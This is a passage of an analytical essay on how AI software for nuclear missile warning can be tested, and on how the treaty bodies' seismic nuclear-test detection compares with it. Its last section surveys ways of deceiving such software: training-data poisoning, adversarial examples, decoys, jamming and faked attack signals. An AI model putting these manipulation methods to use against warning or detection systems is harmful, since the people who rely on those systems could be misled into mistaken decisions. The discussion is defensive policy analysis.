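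Wars provide harder tests than planned events do. During the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Iran launched a salvo at Al Udeid air base in Qatar, and the American air defence system Patriot showed "some capability" against it. The Missile Defense Agency analysed how its systems had performed in real events that year, and DOT&E called the analysis highly valuable for improving software and deciding what to test. Patriot has also defended Ukraine, but DOT&E does not have the US Army's data on how it performed there.

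The service formally accepts a system after it passes its tests. *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system* (Oxford, 2025) reports that the FORGE processing software accepted in September 2025 was the programme's second operational delivery, so each delivery gets its own approval. Space Systems Command's *USSF reinforces resilience of National missile warning architecture* describes a similar acceptance of mobile ground stations that replace equipment from the 1960s and are meant to keep working under attack.

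According to GAO, the Pentagon calls missile warning a "no-fail mission" and wants warnings that are timely, continuous and unambiguous. Testers can check timeliness by measuring delays, and continuity by counting the hours a system was out of service. Whether a warning is unambiguous depends on what else could have caused the sensor reading, and the tests at Clear and elsewhere can cover only the causes that testers thought to include.

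### What the testers say about their simulators

DOT&E says that range safety, security, cost and logistics limit live testing, and it wants rigorously accredited simulators to fill the gaps. To accredit a simulator, engineers fly a real target, record the sensor data, simulate the same flight and compare the results. DOT&E calls the recordings "referent data". It wants the Missile Defense Agency to fly realistic targets before it runs the simulations that will count as official test results, because otherwise there is nothing to check those simulations against.

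DOT&E is fairly critical of the simulators in use. The agency has sped up independent accreditation, but significant gaps remain, including models of the debris left after an interception and a model of Patriot. Since fiscal year 2021, DOT&E has warned that enemies develop new missiles faster than the agency develops targets and models to represent them. Tests have also included too little variety in attack size, countermeasures and jamming. DOT&E reported the same five main challenges, including accredited simulators, for fiscal years 2023, 2024 and 2025.

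The agency had also been building a single simulation of the whole missile defence system, but stopped funding it in fiscal year 2024. DOT&E concluded that the system's effectiveness "cannot be fully assessed without such a tool". It certifies only that the American homeland defence has shown it can stop a small number of ballistic missiles that use simple countermeasures.

With more money, the United States could solve most of these problems by flying more targets at once, observing how the debris behaves and correcting its models. Realistic tests of large raids would also help a warning system, whose software has to track hundreds of missiles. But validating a simulator for attack assessment would require a recording of a nuclear attack as referent data. If an official accredited a simulator for this purpose anyway, a commander might easily assume from the word "accredited" that someone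 had compared it with a real attack.

### What guidance adds for machine learning

Traditional testing assumes that the system in service is the one that passed the test. Engineers often retrain machine learning software, which weakens this assumption. Guidance on testing such software therefore puts more emphasis on the conditions the tests cover and on what happens after the software enters service. NIST, for example, asks developers in its AI risk framework to document how far a system's performance can be expected to hold beyond the conditions in which they developed it, and to monitor the system while it is in use. DOT&E makes realistic conditions, including jamming and cyber attack, the first pillar of its test policy, and says simulators need accreditation with live data.

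Testing every combination of operating conditions is difficult even for launch detection. Suppose the relevant conditions are the season, day or night, clear sky or cloud, ten launch regions and five types of missile. There are then 4 × 2 × 2 × 10 × 5, or 800, combinations. At about 200 space launches a year, it would take at least four years to observe each combination once, and many would never occur, because no country launches every type of missile from every region. Testers might settle for covering each pair of conditions, such as each type of missile from each region, which takes at least 50 launches. They could simulate the missing cases and check the simulator against real launches.

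Testers could add "nuclear attack" to the list of conditions, but every case would be simulated. Documenting this would stop a buyer from mistaking a score on simulated attacks for a detection rate on real ones, but it would not provide data from real attacks.

Monitoring after fielding works well for launches, because other sensors or the launching country's announcement will usually reveal any that the software missed. This monitoring is necessary because the sensors change. The Space Development Agency is putting hundreds of missile-tracking satellites into low orbit, where their speed relative to the ground makes it harder to separate a missile from the background. According to GAO, the agency plans to order a new batch every two years and replace each satellite after about five years. A model trained on data from one batch may therefore perform differently on the next.

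For the same reason, a warning filter needs retesting when it changes. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires further testing when a system changes after its first operational test, but it doesn't cover warning filters because they aren't weapons. The cheapest retest is to run the new version on recordings of old events. This provides independent evidence only if engineers have kept those recordings out of training. The recordings also become less useful each time engineers use them to choose between versions, because the winning version may just suit those particular events.

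### Running new software beside the old

The best available test is probably a long trial in which the new software runs beside the live system. The software receives a copy of the real sensor data and records its verdicts, but operators don't see them and nothing depends on them. Engineers later compare the verdicts with what happened. The data contain real noise, real faults and launches that nobody planned as tests.

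A trial like this also solves the labelling problem when there is no attack. Within about half an hour everyone knows that no warheads arrived, so any verdict of "attack" was a false alarm, even if investigators never learn what caused the strange radar reading, as with the report off Oregon in 1979.

If the software judges 80 ambiguous events a year in a five-year trial and never reports an attack, its false alarm rate is probably below 0.75%, by the rule of three. That limit is far too weak to make an alarm credible in a calm year. But if the software detects 99% of attacks, an alarm in a crisis where the prior probability of attack is 10% would be about 94% likely to be true, even with a 0.75% false alarm rate. If it detects only half of attacks, the figure is still about 88%. Both figures assume that the false alarm rate stays the same in a crisis, which the trial could test only if a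 crisis happened during it.

The trial therefore gives leaders some basis for believing an alarm, but none for being reassured when the software reports nothing, because the trial contains no attacks and so cannot measure the detection rate. Engineers could insert simulated attacks into the copied data. This would expose software that never raises an alarm, but it would not measure how often the software detects real attacks.

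The same method measures both kinds of error in launch detection. If the software received data on 200 real launches in a year and missed none, engineers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1.5%. That would justify letting it sort tracks, at least for launches like those in the trial.

The main practical difficulty is leaving the software unchanged throughout a long trial, which is necessary because a retrained version is a new system. If engineers retrain it for each new batch of satellites, every two years, each version judges only about 160 ambiguous events, and a trial can at best show that the false alarm rate is below about 1.9%. Someone other than the developer should define what counts as an error before the trial and count the errors. A trial also cannot show how operators will behave once the verdicts appear on their screens.

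### Cuts to the test office

Independent counting takes staff, and DOT&E has far fewer than it did in early 2025. That May, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work the law did not require. Hegseth expected this to save $300 million a year and speed up weapons delivery, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said the decision was partly a reaction to the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield.

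The order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30. In space and strategic warfare, the area closest to nuclear warning, the number fell from 14 to 3, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). By January 2026 that group had recovered to nine and the whole office to 45. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of them.

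GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. One gap was in electronic warfare, which matters for warning because an attacker may jam the sensors. A letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) cites GAO as finding that the testing office also lost its contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit that manages the Pentagon's raw test data, and that staff had no access to those data for about two months.

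The cuts may have changed less in missile defence than these figures suggest. Before June 2025, DOT&E observed 3 of the 14 events on its missile defence list, so it was already relying mostly on other people's observations. After that, it observed 2 of 8. But both of those were simulations, so its staff did not watch any of the flight tests in the last four months of the fiscal year.

Amy Henninger became director on 23 March 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. At a 2025 Senate hearing, she had promised to press for "automation everywhere", but not at the expense of live testing, according to Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025). Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. In June 2026 the office was still analysing how many staff it needed.

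On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its public reports. POGO (2026), a group that monitors government spending, found in mid-August that the files were still at their old addresses and copied them. The Pentagon was concerned that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of weaknesses, according to OECD's *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since a list of untested raid sizes could help an attacker. But the law requires an unclassified report, and without these reports outsiders would have little way of knowing which simulators lack accreditation.

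Restoring the staff would improve the evidence on launches, tracks and false alarms, but not on detecting an attack.

### Fail-safe reviews

Another approach is to review the whole system in which the software works. A nuclear fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to minimise the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Congress ordered a US review in 2022, and the reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. The organisation had pressed for the review and has since held workshops with experts and officials from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan.

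In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed a new generation of fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough, because AI may already have shaped the assessments the human relies on. It adds that the people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand the models. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central, and that technologies "can be adequately tested and validated". The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that these assumptions may no longer hold.

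The warning about testing is right for attack assessment, but "no longer" is misleading, because nobody could test the older systems against a real attack either. For launch detection, the assumption still largely holds, provided engineers retest each new version. Reviewers who treated all AI as untestable could reject fault detectors and track filters that would make false alarms less likely.

Reviewers could examine matters that a test of the software alone would not cover, such as whether a filter removes tracks before any analyst sees them, who chose the labels for disputed events, and what operators would do if the software failed during an alert. They could also recommend against using software for attack assessment, which a programme office with a delivery date is unlikely to do. However, they could not supply the missing detection rate. Because these reviews concentrate on preventing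 mistaken use, they might also give less attention to the risk that the software would miss an attack.

Nuclear-armed states can start without a treaty, because each can review its own systems, as Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* notes. European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), a joint statement by five organisations, backs such reviews and raises the use of AI in attack warning as a concern. Jaffery's *Failsafe Reviews* (2026), written after the last US-Russian arms control treaty had expired, presents the reviews as a way for rivals to build confidence in each other. That would probably require governments to publish something about what their reviewers looked at, which they could do without revealing the weaknesses found.

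## Nuclear test detection as a case with real data

No test programme or review can show how often software would detect a nuclear attack, because nobody has recorded one. But engineers can estimate how often it would detect secret nuclear tests, a related problem. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945. The United States alone carried out 1,054, according to Rodgers and Bermudez in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. Most of the tests were underground, and seismometers, which measure ground motion, recorded many of them. Engineers can therefore check software against real cases with known answers, as validation requires.

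The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization runs a global monitoring network with 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337 (CTBTO, 2026). They measure waves in the ground and the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and they sample the air for radioactive material. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty would also allow further checks in disputed cases, but only once it enters into force. Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it first have not done so.

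### How seismologists recognise an explosion

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in all directions, which mainly produces compression waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, which produces strong shear waves. Compression waves move rock back and forth along their path, while shear waves move it from side to side. Compression waves travel faster and arrive first, so seismologists call them P (primary) waves and the shear waves S (secondary) waves. A high ratio of P to S suggests an explosion but doesn't prove one, because uneven rock turns some of an explosion's energy into shear waves, and some earthquakes send weak shear waves towards a particular station.

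A second method compares two magnitudes for the same event. Seismologists calculate one from body waves, which pass through the Earth's interior, and the other from surface waves, which travel along its surface. An earthquake usually produces much larger surface waves than an explosion with the same body-wave magnitude, so an event that measures 5 on the first scale and 3.5 on the second is suspicious. The comparison is less useful for small events, whose surface waves are often too weak to measure.

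Depth can rule out an explosion, because many earthquakes start ten kilometres or more underground, where nobody can place a bomb. For small events, seismologists can estimate depth by comparing a magnitude based on the height of the waves with one based on how long the shaking lasts, because shallow events tend to shake the ground for longer. *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the traditional methods are useful above about magnitude 3.5. Stations more than about 250 km away often don't record smaller events well.

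Radioactive traces can show that an explosion was nuclear rather than chemical, which seismic waves cannot. Nuclear fission produces radioactive forms of xenon, an unreactive gas that can seep out through cracks in the rock. A station in Canada detected xenon about two weeks after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, and a station in Japan detected it 55 days after the third test in February 2013. The monitoring network found none after the second test, in 2009, so failing to detect xenon does not rule out a test.

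### Machine learning in familiar and unfamiliar regions

Much of the machine learning research uses mine blasts and other chemical explosions, which are far more common than nuclear tests. In *Deep Learning Models Augment Analyst Decisions for Event Discrimination*, Linville, Pankow and Draelos (2019) trained two kinds of neural network (a machine learning model with many layers of adjustable values) on 13,313 events in and around Utah. Analysts had labelled 46% of them as quarry blasts and the rest as earthquakes. The networks used 90 seconds of recorded shaking from each station, and their combined classifications across all the stations matched the analysts' labels about 98% of the time.

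Many of the remaining errors were in the labels. Both networks disagreed with the analysts on 120 events within Utah, and a manual review found that the analysts had been wrong on 70% of these. Correcting or removing the wrong labels raised accuracy to 99.1%. This figure may be slightly too high, because the reviewers checked only the events that a network had apparently misclassified. They would have missed any mistake that an analyst and both networks shared.

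Linville and colleagues divided the events between training and testing at random, so events from the same mines appeared in both sets. They expected that new mines or blasting methods might require retraining. They also found that the networks usually gave high confidence scores, even when their classifications differed from the analysts', so low scores were not a good way to choose events for human review. Missile warning software that relies on confidence scores could have the same problem.

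Kong and colleagues tested how well software distinguishes explosions from earthquakes in a region it was not trained on. They used recordings of 90 chemical explosions and nearly 300 earthquakes from Nevada, Wyoming, the area around Mount St. Helens, and the Salton Sea in California. They measured performance as the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen explosion a higher score than a randomly chosen earthquake, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the training and test data came from the same regions, a neural network reached 0.99, and the ratio of P to S waves alone reached 0.87.

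Kong and colleagues then trained on three regions and tested on the fourth, repeating this for each region. The neural network performed much worse in the new regions, while the simple ratio performed only slightly worse. A network that also received the ratio did best there, although it too did worse than in the regions it was trained on. Kong and colleagues suggest that the first network was fitted too closely to its training data, whereas the ratio reflects physical differences that exist everywhere. They warn that a network might even learn to recognise where or when an event happened instead of what caused it.

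Rathnayaka, Maguire and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Versus P/S Amplitude Ratios in Low-Yield Seismic Event Discrimination*, studied the Kiruna mining region in northern Sweden. Their networks reached at least 90% accuracy there, while the ratio of P to S waves did not, but a network trained on American data fell below 90%. They could not tell whether differences in the rock or the blasting caused the lower accuracy. The American explosions were single charges near the surface, while the Swedish miners set off a rapid series of charges 800 to 900 metres down.

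Labelled data from the new region can solve much of the problem. *Deep learning and transfer learning of earthquake and quarry blast discrimination* describes a network trained in southern California that reached 97.5% accuracy there when it combined several stations. After the researchers adjusted it with a much smaller set of data from eastern Kentucky, it reached 99.5% on events there and did better than a network trained only on the Kentucky data.

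Software can abstain from classifying signals where no local labels exist. Linville (2023), in *Effective U.S. Event Classification Through Model Ensembling*, combined models trained on different American datasets so that the software could abstain when it was likely to misclassify a new signal. This would be sensible in missile warning, but engineers would still need to find out whether the software abstained at the right times.

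*Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation* (2026) treats differences between regions as normal and recommends testing on whole regions not used in training. It also describes a "prior shift", in which the signals of each kind stay the same but their proportions change. This can happen when a swarm of earthquakes begins or, in missile warning, when a crisis makes attacks more probable. In *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*, Kharita and Denolle (2025) trained models on about 200,000 recordings from more than 70,000 events in the Pacific Northwest. They also tested them on nearby blasts and on surface events, such as landslides, from around the world. Networks that used spectrograms, which show how the strength of each frequency changes over time, were the most accurate and robust.

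### Training on real nuclear tests

There are enough nuclear test records to train software on them directly, though far fewer than earthquake records. *Machine Learning Methods to Catalog Nuclear Sources From Diverse, Widely Distributed Sensors* describes a training set with 149,326 earthquake recordings and 3,523 nuclear ones. The researchers trained only on P waves because nuclear explosions often produce no detectable S wave.

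North Korea's six nuclear tests, between 2006 and 2017, are a good check on detection software because they took place at a site where nobody had tested before. Researchers can train a model on other countries' tests and then see whether it recognises North Korea's. *Global Nuclear Explosion Discrimination Using a Convolutional Neural Network* reports more than 95% accuracy on ordinary validation data and "promising results" on the North Korean tests, which the researchers had kept out of training.

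At Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, Barama and Kong divided the data more strictly for *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination* (2025). They separated the training and test data by explosion and location, because countries tended to test repeatedly in the same places and a random division would have let the software recognise a test site by its rock. The training set contained 25,170 earthquake examples and the same number of nuclear ones. Accuracy was about 90%. Adding more seismological measurements, such as the dominant frequency of the waves, brought only small improvements.

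Software that judges seismic recordings with 90% accuracy may still help catch treaty violations, because analysts can compare many stations before they decide. But an earlier Livermore project, *Nuclear explosion monitoring with machine learning*, concluded that 98% was not enough for a network that produces millions of recordings a day. At that accuracy, the software would misjudge 20,000 of every million recordings. The researchers described false positives as "mere annoyances" and false negatives as "unacceptable".

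Statistical models that don't use machine learning can also improve on the older methods, some of which misclassified North Korea's 2017 test. In 2024, researchers at the Australian National University and Los Alamos, another American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed one based on how rock deforms at the source of an event. According to Newswise, it raised the success rate on 140 known American explosions from 82% to 99% and identified all six North Korean tests.

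Six correct answers out of six are encouraging, but alone they show only that the detection rate is above about 61%, with 95% confidence. The much larger American record and the physics behind the method justify more confidence. A warning system has no comparable set of real attacks to be tested on, not even one as small as six.

### Earthquakes that hide explosions

Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025), of Los Alamos, showed that natural earthquakes can hide small explosions, which a 2012 report had concluded could not happen. They reduced the height of the waves in recordings of real explosions in Nevada to imitate smaller ones. They inserted these signals into recordings from a group of seismometers in Nevada and ran a detector that searches for signals resembling a known explosion.

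The Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025) reports that the detector found a buried 1.7-ton explosion 97% of the time against ordinary background noise, but only 37% of the time when its signal overlapped with waves from an earthquake within about 100 seconds and 250 km of the explosion. When the researchers repeated the exercise with signals from an earthquake swarm, the detection rate fell from 92% to 16%.

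Carmichael and colleagues chose not to simulate the explosions from scratch because, Carmichael said, there were "too many unknowns" in the high-frequency waves of small explosions to do so accurately. This makes their test more trustworthy, but it was possible only because they had real explosions to scale down. Engineers have no recorded attack to insert among harmless launches in the same way.

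According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025), an earthquake can hide an explosion only if the explosion is so small that just one group of seismometers can detect it and no radioactive traces leak out. The result is therefore a concern for small tests and has little bearing on large ones. Phelan's *North Korea’s Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines* (2026) reports that North Korea's last test registered as magnitude 6.3. But it also reports that scientists have recorded 1,399 local earthquakes since North Korea began testing, so more natural activity could now mask a small test there.

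### Two disputed events

In 2012 the Swedish scientist Lars-Erik De Geer argued that North Korea had secretly carried out very small nuclear tests in the spring of 2010. His evidence was radioactive xenon and other fission products that monitoring stations in the region had collected. Nobody had reported a matching seismic event. In 2015 the seismologists Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen found a signal of about magnitude 1.4 from near the test site on 12 May 2010 and classified it as a nuclear explosion. Another team reexamined the signal in 2017 and concluded that it looked more like an earthquake.

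This case shows how much the label for a small event can depend on the method. A model trained on the 2015 label would learn that such a signal is a nuclear test, and a model trained on the 2017 label would learn that it is not. The radioactive traces didn't establish whether the event was a test either, because someone still had to work out where the gas had come from. The seismologists could at least look for more recordings and publish their disagreement.

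The second dispute is still open. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also said China had used decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the rock. On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from Lop Nur, China's main test site, about 450 miles away, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. China denied having tested, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

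The test-ban organisation said that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test, and added on 17 February that its network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500-tonne threshold, so it could not determine their cause with confidence. Its coordinates place the two events about 60 km apart. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), an analysis by the Japanese institute JIIA, also places them well over 100 km from the test site. These distances count against the American account, but not decisively, because the locations of such weak events are very uncertain.

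NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, also found a small signal from the region. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* quotes its finding that the compression waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which can indicate an explosion. But NORSAR said that earthquakes can look the same, especially when the data come from a single good station, and that it could "not confirm or refute" the allegation.

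The small magnitude does not rule out a substantial explosion. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), based in northern California, notes that decoupling can weaken the signal nearly 100-fold and that ten known tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold change in wave height, so a fully decoupled explosion that registered 2.75 might have registered about 4.75 in solid rock, only slightly below the weakest of those ten tests.

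Other evidence has done little to settle whether the alleged test took place. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the tunnel area from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test, and found no significant changes. They point out that China could have tested elsewhere on the site, or left no visible signs. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish institute PISM, says the United States complained in 2020 that China was blocking the test-ban organisation's access to its seismic sensors. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) compared waveforms to search that day's recordings for small events, and considered the monitoring network's threshold too high to detect decoupled explosions.

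No independent body seems to have confirmed the accusation since then. *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit* (Rombach and Wirth, 2026), a paper from a German policy institute, still treats it as unconfirmed. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The blast, in a tunnel, imitated a decoupled test of the kind that China allegedly conducts, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026). The recordings may help seismologists reinterpret the 2020 signal, but they can't provide the data from a second good station that NORSAR would have liked.

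### What attack warning lacks

Software for detecting nuclear tests can learn from thousands of labelled recordings, and governments can deliberately produce more. In October 2023, American researchers set off the equivalent of 16.3 tons of TNT underground in Nevada, causing a magnitude 1.7 seismic event, according to *Seismic DAS observations of a large underground chemical explosion in dry tuff* (2025). Chemical explosions are imperfect substitutes for nuclear ones, but researchers can measure the difference because they have recordings of both. They cannot make the same comparison for nuclear attacks, because no government can stage a real attack on itself.

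Physics also helps with test detection. An explosion moves rock differently from an earthquake, so seismologists have reason to expect the ratio of P to S waves to help tell them apart even at a site where nobody has tested before. Physics similarly helps missile warning systems predict flight paths, but not judge an enemy's intentions or what a missile is carrying. Seismologists face a milder version of this problem in telling a nuclear explosion from a chemical one, and they solve it by waiting for radioactive gas.

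The arrival or absence of warheads also shows whether an attack warning was correct, but too late for a leader who wants to launch before they land. A real attack might destroy the people and equipment needed to learn from it.

Mistakes in detecting tests are also less dangerous than mistakes in detecting attacks. If software wrongly flags an earthquake as a nuclear test, an analyst can dismiss it the next day. Test monitors can therefore set a loose threshold and accept many false positives to miss fewer tests. A country that might launch on warning can't do the same for attacks, since one false positive could start a nuclear war. False accusations of testing also do harm, such as by giving other countries a reason to resume their own tests, but governments have time to examine them.

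When Linville and colleagues gave one of their networks only about the first nine seconds of each event instead of 90, its accuracy fell from around 99% to 94%, so it made several times as many mistakes. Missile warning software would have minutes of data rather than seconds, but it would face the same trade-off between speed and accuracy.

Even with these advantages, test detection remains difficult for small explosions and unfamiliar regions. The 2020 event at Lop Nur has both difficulties, since the known tests there were much stronger and there are very few recordings of decoupled explosions anywhere. Experts still disagree about what caused a flash over the ocean that an American satellite recorded in 1979. Analysts can leave the cause of the Lop Nur event undetermined after more than six years, but leaders who are prepared to launch on warning have only minutes to judge an ambiguous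 event.

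## False and manipulated sensor signals

A state may set off a test bomb in a large cavity to control the signal that other countries' seismometers record. An enemy planning a nuclear attack could likewise manipulate the signals that warning sensors record, so good test results would not establish that a model can detect the attack, even for tasks with plenty of real data.

A measured error rate predicts future errors only if future events resemble those in the test. Forest fires and faulty circuits meet this condition fairly well because they don't adapt to fool the software, as an opponent does. Suppose an attack could take 100,000 forms and the software would miss 100 of them. If the form were picked at random, the software would miss 1 attack in 1,000. An opponent who knew which 100 it missed would choose one of those, and the software would miss the attack. An opponent who didn't know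 would do no better than chance. The real miss rate depends on how much the opponent knows, which tests on past events cannot measure.

### Kinds of manipulation

Decoys and jamming affect the sensor from outside. A decoy is a real object that looks like a warhead to a radar or infrared sensor, while jamming hides the real signal in noise. Both are much older than machine learning. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that recognises objects in radar images, lists jamming among the kinds of interference the software must withstand.

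An intruder in a data link can alter, add or delete messages between the sensor and the command post, so the software receives false or incomplete data even though the sensor works correctly. NIST's guide to attacks on machine learning (2025) leaves such intrusions to ordinary computer security because they don't exploit the way a model learns.

Tampering with training data, or "poisoning", happens before the software is in use. NIST gives the example of software that detects attacks on industrial plants. Engineers often retrain it on recent plant data because the readings drift over time. An attacker who imitates faulty sensors during retraining can cause the software to miss a real attack later. Engineers would probably have to retrain missile warning software for each new batch of satellites.

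Small changes to an input can mislead a learned model even when a person would notice nothing odd. Researchers make these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, by taking an input that the model classifies correctly and searching for a slight change that causes an error. The change can be physical, as with the stickers that fooled road-sign software and the printed glasses frames that fooled face recognition, both mentioned by NIST.

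Real attackers may not need to design subtle changes for a particular model. NIST describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that passed doubtful cases to analysts. Among 4,600 of these cases, researchers found 100 deliberate evasions, which relied on simple tricks such as cropping or blurring images. A military opponent might likewise prefer an ordinary decoy.

### How easily learned models are misled

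There seem to be no public results on attempts to mislead missile warning software. The closest evidence comes from software that recognises objects in infrared and radar images.

*Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests software that finds people and vehicles in infrared images. Scores run from 0 to 100, and both missed objects and false detections lower them. A standard detector scored 81.6 on unaltered images, between 52 and 63 on images with random noise or blur, and between 8 and 13 on images altered to mislead it. In three of the five kinds of attack, no pixel changed by more than about 3% of the brightness range. Testing only with random noise would have missed most of this weakness.

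The usual defence is adversarial training. Let x be a recording, y its correct label, δ a change no larger than some limit ε, and L the penalty for a wrong answer. Engineers choose the model's parameters θ to solve

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner step searches for the most damaging small change to each recording. The outer step adjusts the model so that this change does less harm.

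Zhao and colleagues added a physical constraint to this method. A car and a pedestrian may change in brightness with the weather, but which of them is brighter usually stays the same, so they trained the software to respect that order. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) used adversarial training on three models that classify military vehicles or ships in radar images. In the table, the infrared rows show scores out of 100, and the radar rows show the percentage of correct answers.

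| Software | Unaltered images | Images altered to mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared, standard training | 81.6 | 8–13 |
| Infrared, best adversarial training | 73.9 | 67–71 |
| Radar, ten types of vehicle, adversarial training | 92–98% | 75–84% |
| Radar, five types of ship, adversarial training | 45–55% | 39–42% |

Adversarial training helps a great deal, but the software still makes many more mistakes when someone is trying to mislead it. The radar model that did best on unaltered vehicle images had an error rate of 2.4% on those images and 24% on altered ones. The training also doesn't protect against every kind of change. Zhao and colleagues' best infrared detector scored 52 on blurred images, below the unprotected detector's 57.

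These scores are upper limits because a stronger attack could only lower them. Researchers have repeatedly announced defences that others soon defeated. NIST cites one team that got past 13 published defences by designing an attack for each. *Auto-ART* (2026) attributes these failures to testing that often uses a single kind of change, when real opponents combine several.

Another method, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and gives the most common answer. Engineers can then prove for some inputs that no change below a certain size would alter the answer. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) notes that more noise gives more protection but loses more detail. The proof covers only small changes, so it would not help against a decoy.

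Researchers have made slow progress in building models that resist small changes to their inputs. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green wrote in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that the problem had no known solution and that machine learning was "not sufficiently mature" for nuclear operations without human control. Rando, Zhang and colleagues still described it in *Position* (2025) as a "toy" problem that remained largely unsolved after a decade of research. NIST also says that building models that are both accurate and resistant to such changes is an open problem.

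Launch detection is probably less vulnerable than these results suggest. Changing the brightness by a few per cent would not hide a large missile's exhaust. Small changes matter more when software makes fine distinctions, such as identifying false tracks or the type of missile detected.

Adversarial training poses a further problem for attack assessment because it starts from real recordings with correct labels. Engineers have plenty of recordings of harmless events, so they can search for small changes that make the software report an attack, and train it to resist them. They have no recording of a real attack to alter, so they cannot find out how small a change would hide one. They could alter simulated attacks instead, but the software would then become robust only to variations on what the scenario writers had imagined.

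### Hidden attacks and invented attacks

An attacker who blinds a radar may give the attack away, because commanders can treat its loss as a warning. Supplying a harmless explanation for the signals would hide the attack better. Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley's *Bolt Out of the Blue*, published on the American defence website War on the Rocks in 2018, describes a hypothetical enemy that spreads false information to persuade American operators that a nuclear explosion high above the Earth was a meteorite. Operators might accept this because they think a surprise attack is very unlikely and tend to look for innocent causes.

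Software could have the same tendency, since every ambiguous event in its real data had an innocent cause. Software that also reads intelligence reports, as the Defense Innovation Unit wants, might take in the false information directly.

Someone could also make sensors show an attack that is not happening. One night in April 2018, a few days after American, British and French air strikes on Syria, Syrian state television reported that air defences had shot down missiles aimed at two air bases. DW's *Syrian media retracts claim of missile attack* (2018) reports that a Syrian military source then said there had been no attack, and that a false alarm had set off sirens and several defensive missiles. Egypt Today's *False alarm set off Syrian air defences* (2018) cites an unnamed pro-government commander who blamed "a joint electronic attack" by Israel and the United States on Syria's radars.

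The commander gave no proof, and *False alarm triggers Syrian state air defences* (Armstrong, 2018) reports that the Pentagon knew of no military activity in the area. A technical fault or a nervous crew could have caused the same false alarm.

An enemy usually has little reason to make a nuclear-armed state believe that it is under nuclear attack, because the retaliation would fall on the enemy. A third country or an armed group might have a reason if it wanted two rivals to fight each other. Cold War strategists called a war started this way a catalytic war. There seems to be no public record of anyone trying to start one by deceiving a nuclear warning system. But an alarm that leaders would doubt in a calm year looks credible in a crisis, so an outsider could wait for a crisis before faking an attack.

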